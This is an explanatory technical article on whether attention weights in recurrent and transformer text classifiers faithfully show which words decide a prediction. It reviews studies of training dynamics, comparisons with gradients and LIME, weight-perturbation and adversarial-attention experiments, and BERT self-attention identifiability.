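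The derivation of the first stage uses a simplified network that averages word embeddings. Each occurrence of a word in a text of L words adds 1/L to the word's count for that text's label. At the start of training, the word's association with a label grows at a rate proportional to its count for that label minus its average count over all labels. For example, if "dull" occurs once in each of nine negative reviews and one positive review, all ten words long, its counts are 0.9 and 0.1. These average 0.5, so its association with "negative" starts to grow at a rate proportional to 0.4. A word with equal counts for all labels gains no association with any of them.

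To test this on LSTM classifiers, Snell and colleagues trained a network whose attention weights were kept uniform. For each position in a text, they calculated the probability that this network would give the correct label if it attended only to that position. They then checked how often the position a normally trained network attended to most was in the top 5% by this probability. For comparison, they trained only the attention layer of a network whose other parameters stayed random, and checked how often the same position was in the top 5% by that network's attention weights.

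| Data set | Chance | Word–label links learned under uniform weights | Attention layer trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 5% | 53% | 9% |
| Amazon | 6% | 52% | 15% |
| Newsgroups | 5% | 65% | 19% |
| AG News | 6% | 39% | 17% |
| SST | 8% | 20% | 14% |
| Yelp | 6% | 18% | 8% |

Word–label links form without learned attention, but attention trained alone ends up far from its usual pattern, which supports the proposed order. However, the agreement is only 18% on Yelp and 20% on SST, even though Snell and colleagues report the best value reached during training. On those data sets, early word–label links account for only a small share of the attention peaks.

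A copying task, in which the network had to repeat 40 words given in random order, gives more direct evidence of cause. When every input contained the same 40 words, each input word occurred equally often with every output word. There were therefore no links between input and output words to learn, and some training runs failed. When each input used 40 words drawn from a set of 60, every run succeeded.

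The second stage is only a rule of thumb when there are more than two labels. Snell and colleagues give an example with three positions and three labels, where the first label is correct. The first position alone gives the correct label a probability of 1/3. The second position strongly favours the third label, and the third position strongly favours the second label, so either one alone gives the correct label a probability below 1%. But splitting the weight evenly between those two positions cancels their errors and raises the probability to 86%, so the best weighting leaves out the position that is most useful alone.

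### Proofs that attention finds predictive words

Lu, Mao and Nayak (2020), in *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models*, study sentences that contain one topic word, which determines the label, and m random filler words. Each word has an embedding and a separate key vector from which the layer computes its attention score. If embeddings start near zero and filler words hardly change during training, the length of a topic word's embedding and its attention score a obey

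length² = 2 (a + (exp(a) − 1) / m)

where the length includes a constant factor for the size of the query. With 20 filler words, a topic word with a score of 3 has an embedding of length 2.8 and about half the attention. A longer embedding goes with a higher score, which increases the word's weight and makes its embedding grow faster. This relation holds for any downstream classifier. If that classifier is linear and stays fixed, they prove that attention converges on the topic word in every sentence and the training loss approaches zero. They expect the same for trained and nonlinear classifiers, and their experiments agree, but they have no proof. In those experiments, classifiers with more capacity led to weaker attention, since they could fit more of the data themselves.

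Real reviews have no single topic word. In the SST training data, "best" occurred in 128 sentences, 103 of them positive, while "powerful" occurred in only 36, all positive. "Best" received more attention at first because it was more frequent, but "powerful" later overtook it. Lu and colleagues found that, across the vocabulary, attention gradually moved from frequent words to words that occur with only one label. Some rare words occur with only one label by chance. A neutral word that occurs in three reviews has a one-in-four chance of doing so.

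Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, prove that a single gradient step already adds the following to each word's embedding, apart from a small error:

(η / 2) f θ

Here η is the step size and f is the number of times the word occurs in positive texts minus the number of times it occurs in negative texts, divided by the number of tokens in the data. They then hold the embeddings fixed and train only the query. Suppose each text has exactly one word that occurs with only one label, and every other word occurs equally often with both. If the query converges to a direction, each single-label word gets the largest weight in at least one text, possibly tied with irrelevant words. Ruling out ties requires a further condition.

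The theorem also requires very wide embeddings. For 100 texts of 10 words, its stated bound exceeds 10^120 dimensions. The proof therefore doesn't cover any network that someone could build, though the result may hold far more widely because the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary.

Wu and colleagues also trained networks on IMDB and Yelp. Words strongly associated with one label had embeddings better aligned with the query. But they had removed punctuation, stopwords and tokens that occurred fewer than 50 times, so the experiments could not show whether full stops or words like "the" would attract weight. They found a similar pattern in a two-layer network, though they compared the query with the original embeddings, whereas the final attention layer computes its weights from vectors that already mix information from several words.

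*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) analyses a task in which positive examples contain a weak signal in a few randomly placed tokens and negative examples are pure noise. Two gradient steps are enough to align the query partly with the signal, so the layer gives more weight to the tokens that contain it. With ideal parameters, attention can detect the signal even if its strength grows only as log L, where L is the length of the text, while linear classifiers that average or concatenate the tokens need it to grow as √L.

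All these results rest on strong assumptions about the network and the data.

| Analysis | What the attention layer reads | Data | What training adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Lu | word embeddings | balanced and symmetric, every word positive, negative or neutral | all parts |
| Lu and colleagues | word embeddings | one topic word per sentence | embeddings and keys, with a fixed linear classifier |
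| Wu and colleagues | word embeddings | one fully predictive word per text, all others evenly split | embeddings for one step, then the query |
| Barnfield and colleagues | separate token vectors | signal in a few tokens of positive examples only | the query for two steps, then the output layer |

All four analyses assume that the attention layer scores each token from its own vector alone. Once trained, the layer therefore cannot use the usual combinatorial shortcut, which signals the label by shifting weight between neutral words. The proofs show that attention can find predictive words when this shortcut is unavailable, but they don't show that training would still direct attention to those words if the shortcut were available.

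In Barnfield and colleagues' setting, someone who saw only the weights could still guess the label better than chance, even though the layer was selecting the right tokens. Positive examples have a few tokens for attention to pick out and negative examples have none, so the weights tend to be more sharply peaked in positive examples.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (2024) proves that a small transformer with a nonlinear downstream part learns in two phases. It first learns to classify every training example correctly while its loss is still large. Attention and the downstream part then change together to reduce the loss. A combinatorial shortcut also depends on this kind of joint training.

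### Weight on tokens that only carry the label

With a recurrent encoder, the polarity score s_i belongs to a hidden state, which may contain information from other words. Suppose the encoder has moved the evidence in "superb film" to the second position, so that the polarity scores are 0 for "superb" and 1 for "film". The same gradient step then moves weight from "superb" to "film", because the hidden state for "film" contains the evidence for the label even though the word itself does not indicate the label.

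Snell and colleagues show that an encoder can move evidence from one position in a sequence to another. They built sequences of 40 random numbers and labelled a sequence positive if it contained the number 1. They then trained a model with uniform attention weights. Early in training, the hidden state at the position of the 1 gave the strongest evidence for a positive label. After much longer training, the hidden state at the last position gave the strongest evidence, regardless of which number was there, and the one at the position of the 1 gave no stronger evidence than average.

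They kept the weights uniform throughout, so they did not observe attention moving to the last position, but the gradient formula predicts that it would if the weights were then free to change. In ordinary training, attention may already have settled on the keyword by then. If the weight did move to the last position in every text, the heat map would mislead, but the label would be encoded in the content of the last hidden state rather than in the weights.

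A token can also gain weight because it happens to produce the training label. Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, prove this for data in which some training labels are wrong. Each example has a relevant token with a strong signal for the true class, a confusing token with a weak signal for the other class, and other tokens with weak signals or only noise. Sakamoto and Sato hold the output layer fixed, so it cannot learn a shared code with attention. Attention can still fit the wrong labels by selecting the relevant token in correctly labelled examples and the confusing token in mislabelled ones. It can do this without a contextual encoder because each token has its own random noise, which lets attention memorise individual training examples.

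The outcome depends on how strong the signal is. In simulations with 20 examples, 20% of them mislabelled, a strong signal kept attention on the relevant token even in mislabelled examples. The network fitted 80% of the training labels and classified all new examples correctly. With a moderate signal, it fitted every training label and still got all new examples right. With a weak signal, attention sometimes went to pure noise tokens that fitted the wrong label, and accuracy on new examples fell to 87%.

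Sakamoto and Sato also retrained only the final attention weights of BERT after flipping 10% of the training labels. As the number of training examples from AG News rose from 20 to 1,000, the training loss still rounded to 0.00, while test accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.6%. This suggests that attention alone fitted the wrong labels there too, though loss and accuracy do not show which words it used.

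### Comparing attention with gradients and LIME

The same quantities explain why attention, gradients and LIME can disagree about a word. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derive formulas for a classifier with one attention layer and no recurrent encoder. With a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding of token t is

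α_t [ g + ((s_t − s) / √d) k ]

Here g is the direction in which changing the embedding raises the token's polarity score fastest, k is the direction that raises its unscaled attention score fastest, and d is the number of entries in a key vector. The first part is the effect of changing the token's content, and the second is the effect of changing its weight. Both are multiplied by α_t, which helps explain why attention and gradient importance often correlate in shallow networks.

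For the same classifier, LIME's coefficient for a word that occurs once is approximately

(3 / 2) (α_t s_t − α′_t s′_t)

where α′_t and s′_t are the corresponding weight and polarity score for the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. If the placeholder has a polarity of zero, LIME recovers 1.5 times the word's contribution to the total. Take the earlier case in which "dull" has a weight of 0.61 and a polarity of 0, while "film" has a weight of 0.22 and a polarity of −8. By this formula, LIME gives "dull" a coefficient of 0 and "film" about −2.6, although "dull" is the darkest word on the heat map. The gradient for "dull" need not be zero, because a slight change to its embedding could change its polarity or its weight.

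The four-word example only illustrates the formula. Lopardo and colleagues prove it for long texts in which all words are distinct and no word takes a large share of the attention. They found that it also matched LIME well on reviews with repeated words. In one review, every method they compared gave "questionable" high importance, but the attention weights ranked "popular" first, whether they used the average or the maximum across heads. Because attention weights are never negative, they could not show which of the two words counted against the film.

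Their classifier scores each token from its word and position alone, so it also cannot shift weight between neutral words according to the label. If a network with a recurrent encoder did shift weight this way, LIME could still credit "superb" for causing the shift, but the heat map would not show that influence.

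## What changing the weights of a trained classifier shows

In 2019, two groups independently changed the attention weights of trained text classifiers and recorded how the predictions changed. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights and searched for very different ones that gave the same output. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith removed the largest weights. Both groups concluded that a high weight is an unreliable sign of what decided the output. Later that year, Wiegreffe and Pinter challenged Jain and Wallace's reasoning and added their own tests. Bai and colleagues proposed the encoding reading only after this work, so these tests were not designed to distinguish it from the selection reading.

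### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of importance. They calculated gradient importance with the attention weights held fixed. For erasure importance, which they call leave-one-out, they removed a word and ran the whole network again, so the attention weights could change too.

Kendall's τ compares how two measures order every pair of words in a text. It is 1 if the two measures order all pairs the same way and 0 if they agree on only half. A value of 0.37 means they agree on about 69% of pairs. The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure, separately for the two classes. The network without a recurrent encoder scores each word on its own.

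| Data set | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, no recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

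The last two data sets consist of hospital discharge summaries, and the tasks are to detect diabetes and to tell chronic from acute anemia. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is low with an LSTM because each hidden state can contain information from all the words. They acknowledge that many irrelevant words could add noise to τ. But that noise should also have affected the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was generally more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out.

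Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing, but later researchers questioned whether such agreement is a good criterion. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with five other explanation methods and found only slight agreement among all of them. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared the top 10% of tokens that different methods selected for a BERT sentiment classifier. LIME and a simple gradient method shared 13% of their tokens, barely more than the 10% expected by chance, while attention and the same gradient method shared 30%.

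*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations differently. The choice of measure therefore partly determines which explanation counts as more faithful.

High agreement between attention weights and gradients would not rule out a combinatorial shortcut either. As shown earlier, a word's gradient in a network without a recurrent encoder contains its attention weight as a factor, which by itself raises the figures in the last column. In the example of the meaningless tokens A and B, A gets most of the weight in positive texts. It would also have the largest gradient, so the two measures would agree even if the word "superb" had caused A to get that weight.

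Leave-one-out is more useful than gradients here because deleting "superb" could move the weight from A to B. A shortcut should therefore lower agreement with leave-one-out more than agreement with gradients. For the LSTM, agreement with leave-one-out is lower in most rows, but usually by less than 0.1. A gap this small is weak evidence of a shortcut, since removing a word also changes the surrounding hidden states.

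### Shuffled weights and alternative heat maps

Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, keeping its hidden states the same, and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts this change was small even though one word had originally received a large weight. The network gave the hostile film review whose heat map highlighted "waste" a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling changed this by a median of 0.006.

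As explained earlier, if the output stays the same when the attention weights are shuffled, that counts against both readings. It probably means that many hidden states already contain the information needed to classify the text. Shuffling had large effects on texts that the network classified as describing a diabetic patient. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these texts strongly indicate diabetes, but a change in output fits either reading.

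However, when a network is very confident, its probabilities can barely change even if the total that decides the label changes a lot. If shuffling the weights moves that total from −8 to −5, the probability of a positive review rises only from 0.0003 to 0.007. The weights may have contributed a lot of evidence that wasn't needed to reach the same label.

For a stricter test, Jain and Wallace searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 when the two sets put all their weight on different words. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum. In the film review, the new weights emphasized "was" instead of "waste", and the probability stayed at 0.01.

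Finding different attention weights that barely change the prediction is easy if every hidden state already encodes the sentiment of the whole review. In the earlier example of such a network, putting all the weight on "film" in "the film was dull" changes the probability of a positive review by less than 0.01, so the search could produce a heat map with only "film" highlighted.

If the values θ · h_i for the four words are instead 0.5, −0.5, 0 and −3, any acceptable alternative must still put more than half the weight on "dull", because no other word has a value negative enough to replace it. The search therefore detects whether several hidden states can give the same answer. It would also find no alternative for a label code that used A and B, because only a large weight on A could keep the total strongly positive. Failing to find an alternative would not, then, show that the highlighted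 word was meaningful.

### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same prediction. If different attention weights give the same output, we cannot conclude that the network made its prediction because it attended to the words highlighted in the original heat map. They treat the alternative weights as an equally plausible explanation, which makes the original one misleading.

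Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention provides an explanation, but not necessarily the only one. They are not surprised that alternatives exist, because a binary classifier reduces the whole text to a single number. A review of 179 tokens has 179 weights, which must add up to 1 and produce roughly the same output as the original weights. These two constraints leave about 177 weights free to vary.

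The reply is right about redundant evidence. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", either word could be enough for a negative label. A heat map that highlights only one would be incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace think a model should highlight all plausible explanations, but they accept that some people may be satisfied with an explanation that gives sufficient evidence.

The word "was" is different because it carries almost no information about the film by itself. It can replace "waste" only if its hidden state contains information from elsewhere in the review. In that case, the original heat map shows the attention weights correctly, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the word "waste" was necessary for the prediction.

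Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, add that an unintuitive heat map is also not necessarily wrong, since it may reflect a real causal relationship. For Wiegreffe and Pinter, whether several very different heat maps for one prediction are a problem depends on what the explanation is for. A plausible account of a decision does not need to be unique, but they agree that such heat maps are a problem for someone who wants to know how the whole network connects inputs to outputs.

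The exclusivity argument is still in use, for example in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*. But it only counters an objection and provides no evidence that the highlighted text mattered.

### Removing the most heavily weighted items

Serrano and Smith tested importance more directly by setting one or more weights to zero. They rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, so that the context vector would not shrink in a way that had not occurred in training. Their classifiers sorted IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews by rating and Yahoo questions by topic, with five or ten possible labels.

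They first removed only the item with the largest weight and compared the result with removing a random item. In the networks based on Yang and colleagues' two-level design, these items were sentences. Removing the top sentence usually changed the output more, but in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the data set, neither removal changed the predicted label. On the data set with the fewest label changes, 8.7% of texts changed label only when the top sentence was removed, and 1.3% only when the random sentence was removed.

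The effect of removing an item from the simple binary classifier is

change in total = α_i (s − s_i) / (1 − α_i)

where s is the total that decides the label and s_i = θ · h_i is the item's value. An item with a large weight has little effect if its value is close to the total. This is common when the encoder has put similar information into every hidden state.

Serrano and Smith next removed items one at a time until the label changed. They compared four removal orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the output with respect to the weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. In the binary classifier, the gradient order depends only on the values s_i, while the product order depends on each item's contribution α_i s_i.

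In the earlier case, "dull" has a weight of 0.61 and a value of 0, while "film" has a weight of 0.22 and a value of −8. Removing "dull" changes the total from −1.8 to −4.5, which raises the predicted probability that the review is negative. Removing "film" instead changes the total to +0.05, which changes the label to positive. The label therefore changes after one removal in gradient order, compared with two in attention order.

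In the 16 networks with an encoder, the attention order usually did better than a random order but worse than the gradient order. In each network, the gradient order beat the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as it lost to it. In ten of the networks, the gradient order was faster in more than half of all texts.

The encoder had a large effect on these results. Some recurrent networks with a single attention layer gave many texts the same label until almost every word had been removed. Labels changed much sooner when the encoder mixed in only two neighbours on each side of a word, and sooner still without an encoder. In networks without an encoder, attention identified the important words about as well as the gradient did, or better, though the product of the two was often better than either.

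A late change of label is evidence against both readings, because by then the pattern of weights is badly damaged and the highlighted items are gone. An early change is compatible with either. Suppose that in a positive text, token A has a value of +5 and a weight of 0.9, while token B has a value of −5 and a weight of 0.1. Removing A leaves all the weight on B and changes the total from +4 to −5. By this test, A would count as the most important item, correctly picked out by its attention weight in a single step, even though neither token means anything.

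In Serrano and Smith's tests, the item with the highest attention weight had more effect than a random one in the vast majority of texts. Bibal and colleagues conclude from these results that the features with high attention weights are not so important to the model, which is too strong as a general statement. Serrano and Smith themselves describe attention as a noisy predictor of importance. They also tested only the items that enter the attention layer, which is a lower standard than testing whether attention identifies the important words of the original text.

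### Is a classifier with altered weights still the trained model?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other main objection is to how Jain and Wallace changed the weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this does not show that any actual model would produce the alternative heat maps. Bibal and colleagues quote a harsher version from Ju and colleagues (2021), who say that a model with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model".

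Jain and Wallace had acknowledged part of this problem, noting that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights. This weakens their claim that the alternatives are equally good explanations, but it does not affect the narrower finding that the trained output layer would give nearly the same prediction under very different weights.

Grimsley and colleagues object on philosophical grounds. They use an account of causal explanation that requires "surgical" interventions, which change one variable while holding the other relevant ones constant. They argue that such interventions are impossible for attention because attention depends on the layers before it, and conclude that attention weights alone cannot give causal explanations.

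The conclusion goes further than the simple classifier justifies. Jain and Wallace held the hidden states constant, and the formula for the context vector gives the exact effect of changing the weights. But nobody can change a word in such a network and hold everything computed from it constant, because a new word alters both the hidden states and the weights. The experiments therefore support claims about how the weights affect the output but provide much less evidence about how the words do.

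Keeping the rest of the network fixed also helps test whether attention acts as another layer of encoding. If the attention weights carry a code, the output layer has learned that code. Scrambling the weights without retraining shows whether the output layer responds to it, whereas retraining would let the network learn a new code or do without one.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) attributes researchers' move from looking at attention weights to changing attention heads and measuring the effects partly to the 2019 findings. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) applies this kind of test to language models. It confirms that the intervention has shifted 16% to 24% of the attention before checking whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Confirming the shift matters because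 an unchanged output means little if the intervention barely changed the weights.

### Uniform weights, random seeds and trained adversaries

In a conference poster, Wiegreffe (2019) explained the reasoning behind the alternative tests. If attention is a faithful explanation, the network should need it to perform well. The weights should also be useful to a model that processes each word without its context. If trained models can have different weights but similar predictions, the weights may be poor explanations.

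Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained networks with uniform attention on six of Jain and Wallace's data sets. The F1 score fell by only 0.4 points on AG News and 0.8 on newsgroup messages. They dropped both from further tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST, where the score fell by 0.9 points, as a borderline case. Vashishth and colleagues found similarly small drops when they trained single-text classifiers with uniform weights.

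They then trained networks from eight different random starting points to see how much the weights vary without any manipulation. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. On texts about patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those texts less remarkable. Stability does not show that attention selects meaningful words, because in Bai and colleagues' experiment with default tokens, attention selected the same meaningless tokens in separate runs.

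To answer their own objection about altered models, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. They call these networks adversaries. The training loss for each text was

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The first term is the difference between the adversary's predictions and the original network's. The KL divergence measures how far the adversary's weights are from the original ones, and λ determines how strongly that distance is favored in training. The table shows the most accurate adversaries whose weights differed from the originals by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of at least 0.4.

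| Data set | F1, learned weights | F1, uniform weights | F1, adversary | Change in prediction | Divergence of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 77.5 | 70.6 | 77.5 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 93.8 | 89.9 | 94.2 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 83.1 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 90.2 | 87.9 | 90.6 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Trained networks can therefore have very different heat maps and almost the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that their adversaries had less freedom than Jain and Wallace's search, which could choose new weights for each text. In one example, the search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words more than 0.1 each. They conclude that the earlier experiment considerably exaggerated how easily the weights can be manipulated.

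With a larger λ, however, some adversaries moved the weights nearly as far as the search did. On IMDB, one adversary's weights had a divergence of 0.615 from the originals, and its F1 score was 90.5. Another reached a divergence of 0.691, essentially the maximum, and still scored 88.8. On SST, the weights could move almost as far with little effect on the predictions.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) takes the trained adversaries as a sign that attention is not always faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the result should make anyone looking for one true interpretation hesitate. AIhub's summary of their work, *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), warns against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encourages researchers to test each task separately.

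The adversaries do not show that the original network did not use the words it weighted most heavily. Training changed the encoder as well, so an adversary can move information about "dull" into another word's hidden state and attend to that word instead. The adversaries also do not show whether the original attention weights selected content or encoded the label, because the new network could replace either method with a different way to reach the same answer.

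### Giving the weights to a network that reads words separately

The strongest result in favour of attention came from giving a trained LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network. This network processed each word without any information about its neighbours, then averaged the results using weights that Wiegreffe and Pinter supplied in both training and testing. The table gives its F1 scores with different sets of weights.

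| Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the simple network | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| From the LSTM | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| From the adversary | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The simple network scored higher with the LSTM's weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the LSTM's weights contain some measure of each word's importance that does not depend on the original model. They also take the low scores with the adversary's weights as evidence that the alternative heat maps are not equally good.

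On IMDB, the adversary scored 90.5 as a complete network, but the simple network scored only 70.0 with the adversary's weights. Labelling every review positive would have scored about 67. So the adversary's hidden states must have supplied the label, even though its weights fell on words that were of little use by themselves. The Anemia dataset was an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to its large share of positive examples and the few words that indicate them.

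The original weights may succeed because they direct the simple network to useful words, such as "dull", or because they pass on the label. The LSTM could encode the label in them because it computed them after reading the whole text, and the simple network has no other source of information about context. A code like the one with A and B would let the simple network classify the texts almost perfectly, and the test would then count a combinatorial shortcut as evidence of word importance.

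When the simple network learned its own weights, it scored each word from the word alone, which rules out a code of this kind. These weights still gained 2.5 of the 4.2 points that the LSTM's weights gained over uniform ones on IMDB, and 29.5 of 34.9 points on the diabetes data. Ordinary selection can therefore produce much of the gain. The rest could come from a code or from legitimate use of context, such as putting less weight on "good" when it follows "not".

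### Withholding the weights when testing another network

Pruthi and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations. They trained "student" networks to imitate a BERT "teacher" that classified IMDB reviews. During training, some students also received the 10% of tokens in each review that an explanation method had marked as most important. At test time, all students received only the text, so a code in the marked tokens could not reveal the answer for a new review.

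Pruthi and colleagues used the tokens marked by the teacher's explanation in two ways. In one, students with attention learned to align their attention weights with the marked tokens. In the other, multitask learning, students learned to predict both the label and which tokens were marked. This also worked for an LSTM without attention. For comparison, Pruthi and colleagues deliberately encoded the teacher's answer in the marks, marking the first 10% of tokens if it was positive and the next 10% if it was negative.

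The table shows how often three of the students gave the same answer as the teacher. The first two used 1,000 reviews to learn to align their attention, and the third used multitask learning with 8,000 reviews. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the input changes step by step from a neutral baseline to the actual text.

| Tokens marked during training | BERT student | LSTM with attention | LSTM without attention |
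|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 78.2% | 85.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 78.2% | 86.4% |
| Label code | 82.8% | 68.0% | 85.7% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 79.5% | 87.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 80.8% | 87.3% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 81.1% | 88.3% |

Attention helped every student, but the label code made the two students with attention much worse. The students could not use the teacher's weights on new reviews, so the improvement suggests that attention had marked words worth learning about. This is better evidence than the simple network test that attention picks out important words, because in that test the weights were available throughout.

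The advantage of attention was clearer when the LSTM without attention had 8,000 training reviews than when it had 4,000. With 4,000, attention raised the LSTM's agreement with the teacher from 71.1% to 78.1%. But random tokens raised it to 75.8% and the label code to 77.4%, so most of that gain did not come from marking useful words.

The test also cannot rule out that the teacher's weights contained information about the label. They could mark useful words and still have a pattern that differs between positive and negative reviews. The teacher was a transformer, so the result does not directly establish what the weights of Wiegreffe and Pinter's LSTM were doing.

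In a smaller study, 30 crowdworkers saw explanations for 40 reviews and then guessed the model's answers for 20 new ones. They were right 69% of the time after seeing attention, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlights. The differences were not statistically significant, so the benefit to other networks did not clearly extend to people.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) controls for a label code in another way, although its explanations are written in ordinary language. It checks whether a second model can predict the original model's answer from the explanation alone. It then separates the explanations that reveal the answer from those that do not, measures how much each group helps, and averages the two results. Human explanations revealed the answer about 85% of the time in one data set and 97% in another. The same comparison would suit Wiegreffe and Pinter's test, where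 a classifier trained only on the attention weights could identify the texts whose weights reveal the label.

### Measuring the information in highly weighted states

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) tested whether attention puts the most weight on the hidden states that contain the most information about the output. They collected the most heavily weighted state from every text in a data set, then the second most heavily weighted, and so on. For each collection, they grouped similar states into 50 to 200 clusters and estimated the mutual information between the clusters and the network's output.

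They then compared the rankings of the attention weights and these estimates, using a version of Kendall's τ that emphasizes the highest weights. With the form of attention described earlier, the average correlation was 0.92 for an LSTM and 0.80 across all encoders. With scaled dot-product attention, the average across all encoders was only 0.45. The correlation tended to be lower when the weights were close to uniform, which is a reason to distrust small differences in shade on a heat map.

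To find out where the relationship came from, Wen and colleagues kept the hidden states fixed and retrained the attention layer. The correlation stayed the same or rose slightly. When they instead fixed the attention weights and retrained the rest of the network, the correlation fell on every data set, by 0.07 to 1.70. This indicates that the attention layer learns to find informative states, rather than the encoder moving information to states that already have high weights.

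Wen and colleagues also repeated the test on adversaries trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and the correlation fell by no more than 0.09. They consider this a sign that attention is robust. But on AG News the adversary's weights diverged from the originals by 0.664, close to the maximum, and the correlation fell by only 0.05. Two almost completely different heat maps can therefore both pass the test. The encoder may have placed the same information in many states, or the adversary's encoder may have moved it.

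Weights that encode the label through their position would also pass this test. If A and B occur in every text, but the largest weight falls on A in every positive text and on B in every negative one, the most heavily weighted states match the labels exactly. Their mutual information with the output would be as high as possible. The estimate therefore includes what the choice of state reveals about the label as well as what the state contains. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they linked the weights to hidden states and not to the original words, so even a perfect correlation would not show which words the prediction depended on.

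## Self-attention in transformer classifiers

A recurrent classifier encodes the text before applying attention, whereas a transformer uses self-attention to encode it. The open question is whether any of the self-attention weights also show which input words decided the label.

### From millions of weights to one label

BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's current vector. The weight that one token gives another depends on the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted average of the value vectors. For a text of 128 tokens, the 144 heads produce about 2.4 million weights, compared with 128 from the recurrent classifier.

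BERT puts a special classification token in front of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how the last step computes the label's probability from that token's final hidden state. An obvious heat map would therefore show the weights that the classification token gives to the words in the last layer, averaged over the 12 heads. However, the 11 earlier layers have already mixed information from other positions into the vectors that those weights apply to.

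In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at its own position. In texts averaging 58 tokens, the median contribution was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. An even split would give 1.7%, so a token usually influences its own position more than any other token does. In the last two layers, however, another token had the largest influence at 30% of positions. A simple linear map could still identify the original token from 93% of the final vectors. The vector for a word such as "dull" can therefore identify that word even when most of its content comes from the context.

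In the first layer, the classification token has the same query in every text, so each word's score depends only on the word and its position. This rules out the usual combinatorial shortcut. From the second layer on, a shortcut becomes possible because mixing has added context to both the queries and the keys.

### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative attention weights that barely changed a prediction. Brunner and colleagues prove that in a long enough text, an attention head's weights can be changed without changing its output at all, except in extreme cases where one token has all the weight.

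Suppose a head's value vectors have only two entries, and the text has four tokens.

| Word | Value vector | Original weight | Alternative weight | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 2) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| film | (1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| was | (3, 1) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| dull | (4, 0) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The original and alternative weights both give the output (2.4, 0.8). The value vectors of "the" and "dull" have the same sum as those of "film" and "was", so taking 0.25 of weight from each word in the first pair and adding 0.25 to each word in the second leaves the output unchanged. Later layers receive the same numbers, but "dull" is the darkest word on only one of the two heat maps.

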